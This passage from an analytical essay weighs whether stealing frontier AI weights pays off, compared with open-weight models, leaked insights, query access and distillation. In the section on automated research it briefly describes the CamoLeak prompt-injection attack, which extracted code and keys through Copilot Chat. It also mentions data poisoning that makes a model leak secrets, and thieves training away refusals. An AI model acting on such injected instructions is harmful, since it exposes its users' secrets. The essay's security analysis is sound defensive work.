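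Aschenbrenner's claim that one theft is enough depends on something like the last case. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, even at a leading developer, which suggests the waits would lengthen. A thief could shorten them by adding chips and staff, but it could have done that without stealing anything.

Diminishing returns affect the leader as well, and probably sooner, because the leader is further along. If algorithmic improvements eventually run out, as *AI 2027* supposes, the thief and the leader will reach the same limit, and the stolen model only determines how soon the thief gets there. The stolen model is most valuable when many improvements remain and the leader is finding them quickly.

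### What a thief could download instead

Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, so a thief who steals a better one gains only its advantage over the open models. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo was 177.

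If the best open-weight model lags the leading closed model by 93 days, and METR's doubling time of 131 days holds, the closed model would handle tasks about 1.6 times as long. A thief would have about three months before open-weight models caught up with its stolen copy. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so even a Chinese laboratory with weak models of its own may now have less to gain from theft than the seven-month average suggests.

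These are overall figures, and the lag seems longer for the kinds of work that research involves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed like a closed model from four months earlier on narrow cybersecurity tasks, and like one from seven months earlier on longer exercises. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

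Tests that developers cannot prepare for also produce larger gaps. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared the model with closed ones. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview 99.5 per cent, but both scores are too close to the maximum to measure the gap well. On an unpublished CAISI test, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1 per cent. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test.

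CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Kimi may have a similar weakness despite its short lag. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that an earlier Kimi model performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

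None of these tests measures research ability directly. A better comparison would give an open-weight model the open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave to Claude. Until someone does that, six to eight months seems a more reasonable guess for research than three months, because research is mostly long tasks with no published answers.

The lag is longer still for unreleased models, because these comparisons start from models that outsiders can test. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open-weight models match it four months after that. A thief who takes it on the first day of internal use has it for seven months before anyone can download an equally capable one. With a four-month doubling time, the stolen model's horizon is 3.4 times as long as that of the best open-weight model at the time of the theft, compared with twice as long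 if the thief waits for the release. If the developer never releases the model, the thief's advantage lasts until a rival's public model matches the stolen one.

The supply of free models could also shrink. Every model in TecAdmin's November roundup is closed, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. If the Chinese companies that now publish their best models stopped, stolen weights would become more valuable, even if American models improved no faster.

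### Stealing now or waiting

If a stolen model's value depends on how far ahead it is, a thief has to choose carefully when to steal. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders expect to get only one chance. They could steal Agent-1 in mid-2026, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain's security becoming too strong for them to breach.

They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027 in an operation that is quick rather than stealthy. They use an insider's credentials to take about 4 per cent of the model from each of some 25 servers in under two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

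*AI 2027*'s progress multipliers allow a rough comparison between stealing Agent-1 and stealing Agent-2 later. If China stole Agent-1 on 1 July 2026 and got a multiplier of 1.5, each month with it would add half a month of extra algorithmic progress. If China instead stole Agent-2 on 1 February 2027 and got a multiplier of 3, each month would add two extra months. This assumes that neither copy improves and that China has no other AI help.

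| Gains counted up to | Extra progress from Agent-1 | Extra progress from Agent-2 | Chance of success at which waiting breaks even, relative to an immediate theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | 4.5 months | 4 months | 1.1 times as high |
| 1 July 2027 | 6 months | 10 months | 0.6 times |
| 1 January 2028 | 9 months | 22 months | 0.4 times |

If China waits, it loses seven months of help from Agent-1, but Agent-2 makes up for that by about the middle of April 2027. If China cares about its position in July, it should wait unless OpenBrain's new security would cut the chance of a successful theft by more than 40 per cent. A chip shortage would not change this as long as it reduced the gains from both models by the same proportion.

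The assumption that the copies never improve matters more. If China could improve its copy as fast as OpenBrain improves the original, raising the multiplier steadily from 1.5 to 2 by February, an early theft would yield about 10 months of extra progress by July 2027. Waiting would yield the same amount but increase the risk that OpenBrain improves its security first, so China would have a reason to steal early.

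China's own progress is a reason for it to wait before stealing a model. In the scenario, its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. At that pace, DeepCent would match the stolen Agent-1 by early 2027, and the copy would have added only about three months of progress. Agent-1 is also available to the public by then, whereas OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself.

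Waiting can also cause a theft to fail. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 too but gets nothing, partly because it has waited too long and partly because its spies have not infiltrated the right places.

The dilemma exists only if the first theft rules out a second. Banerjee accepts that a developer might tighten its security enough to leave attackers with one chance, but he wouldn't be surprised if they had many, because security is hard. If they do have many, China could steal Agent-1 in July and Agent-2 in February.

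## Insights that leak through people, code and records

The fifth premise is that the thief has no easier way to get the same benefit. A stolen research model is useful because it can find new methods, but the developer is finding them too. A rival that could learn the developer's methods from a talkative employee or a badly protected document would have less use for a model that might rediscover them.

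Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* in 2024 that this was already happening. He said that thousands of people had access to the leading laboratories' most important secrets, that the companies hardly vetted them, and that a spy could learn a lot at San Francisco parties or by looking through office windows. He had worked at OpenAI, so he was well placed to know, but most of his evidence was anecdotal. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night. Chinese laboratories still trailed by about seven months on average, so either having the American methods wasn't enough to catch up, or the developers were keeping at least some of their secrets.

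### How insights get out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues looked for leaks more systematically. Ten experts attended their two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten more sent written answers. The experts judged which attack methods each of RAND's five classes of attacker could carry out. The final list has 44 methods, 38 of them from RAND's earlier study of weights. The six new ones are watching or listening from outside a building, planting devices inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, learning them from former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to somewhere less secure.

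Most of the new methods work because an insight can be very small. A microphone can record a few minutes of technical talk, for example, but not terabytes of weights. Small insights can be among the most valuable. Workshop participants said that even the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer, could leak through an overheard phone call. Other insights, such as a training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code, are much harder to pass on.

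The experts worried most about human channels, which they rated highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. A researcher at a conference may answer a stranger's friendly questions without realising that the answers are secret. People who change jobs may not recognise which parts of their knowledge belong to their old employer. The experts thought amateurs could also exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and the open-source software that most AI developers build on. These attacks take little skill because they rely on the defender's mistakes.

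Some insights leak through the product itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of a reasoning model as one that outsiders easily notice. OpenAI demonstrated such a model, o1, and Brundage points out that a few months later DeepSeek described a similar approach in its R1 paper. Vetting OpenAI's staff would not have hidden that the approach worked.

The workshop ratings show which attacks are possible, but not how often developers lose insights or how much rivals gain from them. Only one participant was an expert in AI research, compared with three in human intelligence and three in hardware security, so the group knew more about how spies work than about which details a rival laboratory would need. The participants' backgrounds also affected their answers. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed and electromagnetically shielded rooms were worth the money,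 while most from the intelligence world considered them essential against a capable state.

### A theft at Google

At least one theft of AI trade secrets has led to a conviction. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. While pitching his company in China, he had an intern use his badge so he would seem to be at the office, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, which cites the broadcaster KQED.

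In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found no indication that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, and in October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four others, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

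Ding copied the files for almost a year without needing any hacking skill. They described Google's chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This information could help a company train and run models more efficiently, but it does not explain how to design a better model. The jury could convict Ding without deciding whether a rival had built anything with the files.

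Court cases probably reveal only a small part of the leakage. Ding left a trail because he copied documents, but a researcher who remembers a training trick and mentions it at a new job leaves very little evidence.

### Compartments and what they cost

The experts broadly agreed that developers should protect insights through compartmentalisation, so that each person knows only some of the secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe increasingly strict versions. At security level 2, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3, it sets up formal compartments, each with a member list and its own confidentiality agreement. At level 4, it separates the compartments with encryption, so that even an administrator in one cannot read files in another. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Each compartment also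 buys its equipment through separate channels, in case a foreign state has tampered with one supplier.

The top levels would change how researchers live as well as how they work. At level 4, the company would restrict their international travel, require them to report relationships, review what they publish and screen them when they leave secure areas. At level 5, people working on the most sensitive insights would need a government clearance or something similar. They could work only in approved, physically isolated facilities, and the company might house them on site. It would make no exceptions to the rules, even if its systems were down.

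Strict compartments also slow research, because AI researchers often need to combine findings from different areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this conflict between security and research to be greater for insights than for weights. A company can lock a file in a data centre without limiting what its staff say to each other. Brundage adds that American companies depend on many researchers who are not citizens, so they could not realistically require a security clearance for everyone. If those researchers left, a company could lose the advantage it was trying to protect.

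The lower levels are much cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that most developers have already taken the measures at levels 1 and 2 or could do so quickly. Those measures might stop opportunistic hackers, but a determined insider like Ding is a level 3 threat, and a foreign intelligence service is a level 4 or 5 threat.

### How many people know the secrets

Dean tries to quantify the insider problem in his supplement to *AI 2027*. He ranks the last month's information by usefulness and considers the top 10 kilobytes, or about 1,700 words of plain text. A developer reaches a given security level for secrets if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the corresponding class of attacker from taking more than 1 kilobyte of this. A spy could defeat that security by passing on one long paragraph a month.

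This measure suits a finding that fits in a sentence, such as Chinchilla's. It is less suitable for a complicated training system, because a thief who got only a tenth of the code might not be able to use it. Dean doesn't explain why he chose 10 kilobytes.

He estimates that about 1,000 people at the leading American company had broad access to its secrets in 2024, and expects about 2,000 through 2026. He expects automated research and government pressure to lead the company to cut this to 200 in 2027, and then to about 100 by the end of that year. He assumes that 0.5 per cent of these people are initially passing secrets to China, either as spies or under coercion, and that the share peaks at 1 per cent in 2026. The 0.5 per cent figure roughly matches the rate of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project.

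If each of $n$ people has an independent chance $p$ of being compromised, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The table uses Dean's peak rate of 1 per cent. The last row is for a group of 30, in line with Aschenbrenner's guess that only dozens of people need the key details of a breakthrough.

| People with access | Expected number compromised | Chance of at least one |
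|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | Almost 100 per cent |
| 200 | 2 | 87 per cent |
| 100 | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 30 | 0.3 | 26 per cent |

Cutting access from 2,000 people to 200 removes 18 of the 20 expected leakers but barely reduces the chance of having at least one. Dean also thinks a group of 200 would probably include a spy or someone acting under coercion. He predicts that cutting the group to 100 would remove this person, which seems optimistic unless better vetting also lowers the proportion of leakers.

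Compartments help more than the table suggests, because they limit what each leaker knows. Suppose the developer divides 200 people into ten groups of 20, and each group knows a different tenth of the insights. Each group has an 18 per cent chance of including a leaker, so on average the thief gets 18 per cent of the insights. If all 200 people knew everything, the thief would have an 87 per cent chance of getting all the insights.

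These results depend on a rate that nobody has measured at an AI company. The Manhattan Project was a secret wartime programme run by the army, while AI companies recruit internationally and lose staff to competitors. Dean also assumes the number of people with access.

### What changes when agents do the research

Automation could reduce the number of people who need to know each result. People at leading developers still choose research priorities and judge the findings, so they have to know what the experiments showed. If agents designed the experiments and passed the results to other agents, most staff would not need to know them. Dean relies on this when he predicts that the number of people with access will fall to 200 and then 100.

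Using agents for research would also close some of the channels that worried the experts most. An agent doesn't go to conferences, and no competitor can hire it. The developer decides which files it can open and can erase its working memory when it finishes a task. If agents did nearly all the research, most new insights would exist only as files in a data centre, like the weights.

But agents also leave detailed written records. Human researchers settle many questions in conversation and forget most of their failed experiments. An agent's commands, results and intermediate reasoning are all text, which a developer has good reason to keep so that people can check the work. The records would include the failures, which are not in the weights.

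A complete record of what automated researchers write would be large. If 3,200 copies of a model each write 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, they produce about 1.7 terabytes of text in a month, nearly as much as the 2 terabytes that Dean gives for a model's weights. Compression might reduce the text to a quarter of its size, but that would still be a lot of data to smuggle out of a data centre.

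Nobody can read that much text, however, so the agents would have to write summaries. If they ran 10,000 experiments in a month and wrote a 3-kilobyte page about each, the summaries would take up only 30 megabytes, about the size of a few photographs. That would be five times as many pages as Ding took from Google in nearly a year. A ranked list of the 100 best results would take up 300 kilobytes. To get the same information from people, a spy might have to recruit someone on every team.

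AI tools could also leak the information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may show secret code to an employee who isn't allowed to open it. They cite CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat. In 2025, security researchers showed that the attack could extract source code and access keys from private repositories. It used prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a model will read. An agent that could search all of a developer's research records would be a much better target.

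A developer could restrict each agent to one compartment, but the agents would then repeat one another's failures and miss useful combinations of ideas, just as people would. The developer would therefore be tempted to let at least one agent read everything. Automation could make insights much safer if the developer enforced strict compartments, but much easier to steal in bulk if it didn't.

The period before research is fully automated may be the most dangerous. OpenAI's agents already work more hours than its researchers, so they must be producing a lot of written material, but people still know the important results. A spy could target either the people or the records. In Dean's forecast, the number of people with access also peaks in 2026 and is cut sharply only after China steals Agent-2.

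### Whether leaks make weights less worth guarding

The more insights leak, the less a thief gains from also having the model. Suppose a developer finds 30 useful insights a month, and a rival that stole its research model could find 10 more a month than it does now. A spy who passed on a tenth of the developer's insights would supply 3 a month, so the model would be worth more to the rival. If the spy could read all the summaries, they would supply 30, and the model would add fairly little. The spy and the model would supply the same number if a third of the insights leaked.

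A developer that protects its insights well gives rivals a stronger reason to steal its weights. Even when insights leak freely, stealing the weights has some advantages. The thief can use them at once, and can keep using them even if the developer catches the spy and cuts off the supply of insights.

Brundage reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argues that secrets matter only because they help someone who has the hardware make better weights or use them more effectively. Governments can control hardware to some extent. He also says that most computing hardware runs models rather than training them, so it matters who has the best models, even if the methods behind them leak.

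Brundage compares weights to the private keys on which internet security depends. Billions of people rely on those keys, but almost nobody needs to handle them. In the data centre he imagines, moving the weights out would require approval from several people. Equipment at both ends of each cable would let only certain kinds of data through, up to a daily limit, and well-funded testers would repeatedly try to break in. He admits that building this would be hard. It would probably require confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, and he says the versions available when he wrote could not handle the largest models.

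If Brundage is right, weights are easier to defend than insights, but that doesn't settle which to defend first. A two-year-old model's weights are as easy to guard as a new model's, but much less worth guarding. Brundage is asking only which large security project companies and governments should undertake together, and he thinks some secrets are worth protecting for a while too. A company could agree with him and still begin with basic protection for its insights, because that costs so little.

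Deciding whether to accept measures that slow research is harder. Brundage says a company could not tolerate a measure that halved its pace, though he thinks most would slow it far less. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a 10 per cent slowdown could be bad for one company competing with others but good for the country, if the alternative was losing everything to China.

Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on how much leakage it prevents. Suppose a developer advances by 3 units a month, and a foreign rival advances by 1.2 from its own work and 1 from leaks. The developer's lead grows by 0.8 units a month. This table shows how different security measures would change that lead.

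| Security measure | Developer's pace | Rival's pace | Monthly growth of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 per cent slower, stops a quarter of leaks | 2.7 | 1.95 | 0.75 |
| 10 per cent slower, stops half of leaks | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 50 per cent slower, stops all leaks | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

In this example, a 10 per cent slowdown is worthwhile if it stops more than 30 per cent of the leaks, but halving the pace of research is never worthwhile. A domestic competitor that took no precautions would gain 0.3 units a month on a developer that accepted the 10 per cent slowdown. Aschenbrenner therefore wants every American laboratory to accept the same restrictions.

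Automation weakens one of Brundage's reasons for concentrating on weights. Protecting insights is difficult today largely because they are in people's heads, and restricting people makes them less productive. Agents can work in an isolated building more easily than people can. If they did most of the research, a developer could keep many of its insights in the same data centre as its weights with much less loss of productivity.

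The difference in size would remain. If a developer limited outgoing data so that stealing 2 terabytes took a century, a thief could still steal a kilobyte in less than two seconds and the 30 megabytes of summaries in about 13 hours. To protect the summaries, the developer would have to check the content of outgoing data as well as its volume.

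## Using the model through its provider instead of stealing it

A rival that wants a frontier model to do its research may not need to steal it, because developers sell access to most of their models by the token. This weakens the fifth premise only to the extent that the rival can buy the same help a stolen copy would give.

### How research through query access works

The rival runs agent software on its own machines. The software sends the provider's model a task, the relevant code and the results so far. The model replies with a command or a change to the code. The software carries this out on the rival's chips and sends back the outcome. An agent trying to reduce a training run's memory use might repeat this loop hundreds of times.

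Models on sale can already do useful work of this kind. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports Google's own claim that Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, has improved inference for Gemma 4, another Google model. A paying customer could ask Argon for the same kind of help with a different model.

Query access suits a rival that is short of chips, because the provider's chips run the model. In the earlier example, the thief had 16,000 chips and used a fifth of them to run its stolen copy. A customer could use all 16,000 for experiments, a quarter more than the thief. Under the square-root version of Whitfill and Wu's formula, that would make its research effort about 12 per cent higher than the thief's.

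Customers also get better models as soon as the provider releases them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer MiniMax was collecting Claude's answers to train its own model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Holding the weights has other advantages:

| | Query access | Stolen weights |
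|---|---|---|
| Volume | As much as the provider will sell | As much as the thief's chips can run |
| Price | A charge for every token | Chips and power, plus the cost of the theft |
| Refusals | The provider decides | The thief can train them away |
| Further training | Little or none | The thief can train the copy on its own experiments |
| Secrecy | The provider receives the rival's code and results | The thief's work stays on its own machines |
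| Cut-off | At any time | Never |

### What it would cost

Argon initially costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and the prices later rise to $4 and $20, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Suppose a research agent reads 10 million tokens a day and writes 1 million. It reads much more than it writes because the software usually resends the task history at every step. At the later prices, the agent costs $10 \times 4 + 1 \times 20 = 60$ dollars a day, and 1,000 agents cost about $22 million a year.

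The cost of using a model through its provider depends on the model and on caching, which lets the provider charge less for text the model has recently processed. Google discounts cached input by 95 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026).

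| Prices | One agent, per day | 1,000 agents, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Argon, introductory | $30 | $11 million |
| Argon, later | $60 | $22 million |
| Argon, later, with nine-tenths of the input cached | $26 | $9 million |
| Fable 5.2 | $120 | $44 million |

If a frontier researcher costs an employer $1 million a year, an assumed round figure, then the $22 million for a thousand agents would pay for 22 researchers. The agents would be worth the money if together they did as much as 22 good researchers. OpenAI seems to think spending at this rate is worthwhile. Its median researcher uses $600 of model output a day, which would pay for ten of these agents, so 100 researchers using that much would spend as much as 1,000 agents cost.

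Running a stolen copy would be cheaper, but perhaps not by much. Suppose again that the model uses 1 trillion weights per token, and that chips reach 10 per cent of their full speed when it writes and 40 per cent when it reads, because it can process many input tokens at once. The thousand agents would then need about 810 chips, which would cost $14 million a year at an assumed $2 an hour each. If the model used only 200 billion weights per token, the chips would cost less than $3 million a year.

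So the thief would save $8 million to $19 million a year. That might pay for a level 4 operation on RAND's scale (up to $10 million), but not for the largest level 5 operations ($1 billion).

Price matters more at the scale of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3. At $60 a day each, 200,000 agents would cost $4.4 billion a year, and a thief with about 160,000 chips to run them could save at least $1.5 billion. A state with that many chips might steal the weights just to save the money. It would also have trouble buying the access, since no provider would sell $4 billion of it without knowing who the customer was.

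### What a customer gives up

Refusals are a minor obstacle to AI research today. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but a request to speed up training code looks like ordinary programming. A provider could try to block AI research too, but it would have to turn away the many legitimate customers who train models or find a way to distinguish them from the people it wants to stop.

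Secrecy is a bigger problem for the rival. Anthropic says it traced accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and identified MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Those companies were mostly collecting Claude's answers, whereas a rival that used Claude for its research would have to send Anthropic its code, its results and some of its unfinished ideas. It could keep its most valuable projects away from Claude, but then Claude wouldn't speed them up.

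Customers also can't change the model much. They can put their research notes in a prompt, but they can't train the model on thousands of their own experiments to try to improve its research taste. Someone with the weights could try this, and could also use the copy as the starting point for a new model.

The provider can also cut off access at any time. If access doubled the pace of a rival's algorithmic research but ended after three months, the rival would have gained three months of extra progress. It would keep the methods it had found but return to its old pace. A provider has the most reason to cut off a foreign rival once its models can do most of the research, which is also when losing access would slow the rival most.

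### Who may use the strongest models

American developers already refuse to sell to many of the rivals that governments worry about. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and OpenAI's products are unavailable there too, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate, including any company more than 50 per cent owned by firms headquartered there. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), is that such companies could use Claude to advance their own AI development. The Decoder called the ban the first such policy from a major American AI company and noted that it also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea.

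Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude despite the ban. If each step of an agent's work sends the model 50,000 tokens, an agent reading 10 million tokens a day makes 200 exchanges, and 1,000 agents would reach 16 million in 80 days. The exchanges Anthropic counted may have been much shorter than that. Anthropic also used the episode to argue for export controls, so it had a reason to stress the scale. Even so, the number is large enough that a ban can't be assumed to prevent research through query access.

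Rivals in permitted countries can use the large American providers' models, but the terms of service forbid using them to develop competing models. A provider may be able to recognise a company collecting answers in bulk, but a competitor's engineer who asks for help with a bug looks like any other customer.

In 2026 developers also began releasing their strongest models in stages. Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from February to June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 only to verified organisations working on cybersecurity or the life sciences. Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, so an AI researcher probably loses little by using Fable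 instead.

OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model, because it wanted more time to meet its safety criteria. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use and integration into other products, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

*Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported on 30 September that Google first gave Argon to a small group of testers working on cyber defence. Google vetted these organisations and barred them from reselling or sharing their access. About two weeks later it opened Argon to paying developers and businesses, so permitted customers had only a short wait.

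### Models that nobody outside can use

Customers can't query a model that the developer never offers. An opinion article in *The Cipher Brief*, a national-security publication, argues that unreleased models, including those that specialise in AI research, are the ones most worth protecting (*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*).

There is good evidence that AI companies have unreleased models stronger than their public ones, but little evidence of how far ahead these models are. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an internal "Model 2" stronger than Mythos 5, its top public model at the time. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public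 ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Some employees doubted that the companies could ever release these models safely, and the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and none gave a measurement. The best public example is from mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, which are used to check proofs by computer, said they had verified it. The proof is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model can choose good experiments in AI research.

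The Mythos delay gives a rough idea of the gap between public and internal models. If a developer holds each model back for four months and the time horizon of its internal models keeps doubling every 131 days, METR's figure, the newest public model has about half the time horizon of the best internal one. If the developer stopped releasing models, its customers would fall further behind every month.

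### When access replaces theft

Suppose a rival's algorithmic research would go three times as fast with the developer's best model, twice as fast with the developer's previous model and 1.6 times as fast with the best open-weight model. These speeds are invented, but their order is plausible given Epoch AI's finding that open-weight models trail by about four months. The table leaves out the other advantages of holding the weights, such as secrecy.

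| Developer's best model | Rival's access to public models | Rival's pace without theft | Extra months of progress from each month with the stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| On sale | No | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Withheld | Yes, to the previous model | 2 | 1 |
| Withheld | No | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Buying access to a model replaces stealing its weights when the best model is available to customers, the rival can use it in large volumes, and the rival doesn't mind the provider seeing its work. These conditions fit a domestic competitor with routine engineering problems fairly well, but not a foreign government's secret project, even if the government could get access for a while.

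Withholding the best model makes theft more attractive to rivals that were using it, including any that used it despite a ban. It changes nothing at first for a rival that the ban had shut out, but over time it might, because the developers of open-weight models, which that rival can still use, also learn from public models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American laboratories closely. Following them includes training on their models' answers, copying efficiency gains they have already proved, and espionage, so the estimate doesn't isolate the value of query access. But it supports the article's argument that delaying releases would leave Chinese laboratories with less to learn from.

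A developer can be right to withhold a model even though doing so makes theft more attractive. In the example, a rival works at three times its normal pace with the best model and twice its normal pace without it. If the developer withholds the model and the rival has a one-in-five chance of stealing it, the rival's average pace is $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.2$. Withholding therefore slows the rival on average unless the theft is certain to succeed. It also lets the developer protect its lead by protecting the weights, which would not work if the rival could buy access.

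Developers may also start to limit their own use of new models. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Tech Trenches adds that safety and security research is exempt, that outsiders can't check whether Anthropic follows the rule, and that Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Under that proposal, a thief who stole a new model on the first day could use it to build better models up to 90 days before the developer could.

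## Training a copy on the model's answers

A rival can also use query access to train its own model on the provider's answers, which is called distillation. The provider can't cut off the new model, read the research the rival does with it, or make it refuse a request, so the rival gets most of the advantages that stolen weights have over query access. Distillation could make theft unnecessary if the new model learned enough of the original's ability to do research.

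### How a student learns from a teacher

Researchers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) says Google researchers developed this technique, called distillation, in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, also says developers routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way.

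In the original method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program runs both models on the same text and, at each position, measures how far apart their probabilities are. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{x} p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

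Here $p(x)$ is the teacher's probability for token $x$ and $q(x)$ is the student's. For each token, the program divides the teacher's probability by the student's, takes the logarithm and multiplies it by the teacher's probability. It then adds up the results. The total is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge, so the program adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.

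Suppose a research note stops at "The gain may be noise, so we should", and only three words could follow. The teacher gives "repeat" a probability of 60 per cent, "extend" 30 per cent and "publish" 10 per cent. The student gives them 20, 30 and 50 per cent, so the divergence is about 0.50. If training moves the student to 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the divergence falls to 0.04. The student now gives "repeat" the highest probability, as the teacher does, and roughly matches the teacher on the other two words.

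This method needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, at every position. It is also much simpler if both models use the same tokenizer. Providers of closed models generally give customers only the text, or the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. A thief who has the weights can compute all the probabilities, and so could distil the model more efficiently than a customer could.

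A customer can instead train the student on sampled answers. The customer sends the teacher many prompts, throws away the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest one token at a time, as in pretraining. Each answer contains the tokens the teacher produced but not the probabilities of the alternatives. Likely tokens turn up more often, though, so with enough answers the student's probabilities still move towards the teacher's. This method needs only ordinary text from the provider, but a lot of it.

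The teacher can also grade the student. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The teacher's replies can be very short, but the rival needs new scores as the student changes. Grading gives the student feedback on its own mistakes, which may never appear in the teacher's answers.

A rival can also have the teacher write exercises for the student. Anthropic says some distillers try to collect tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. If each task comes with an automatic test, the student can practise on it without further help from the provider.

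### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The table gives Anthropic's figures for each laboratory. The last column uses an assumed 5,000 tokens per exchange, since Anthropic did not publish a token count.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude, according to Anthropic | Tokens, if each exchange had 5,000 |
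|---|---|---|---|
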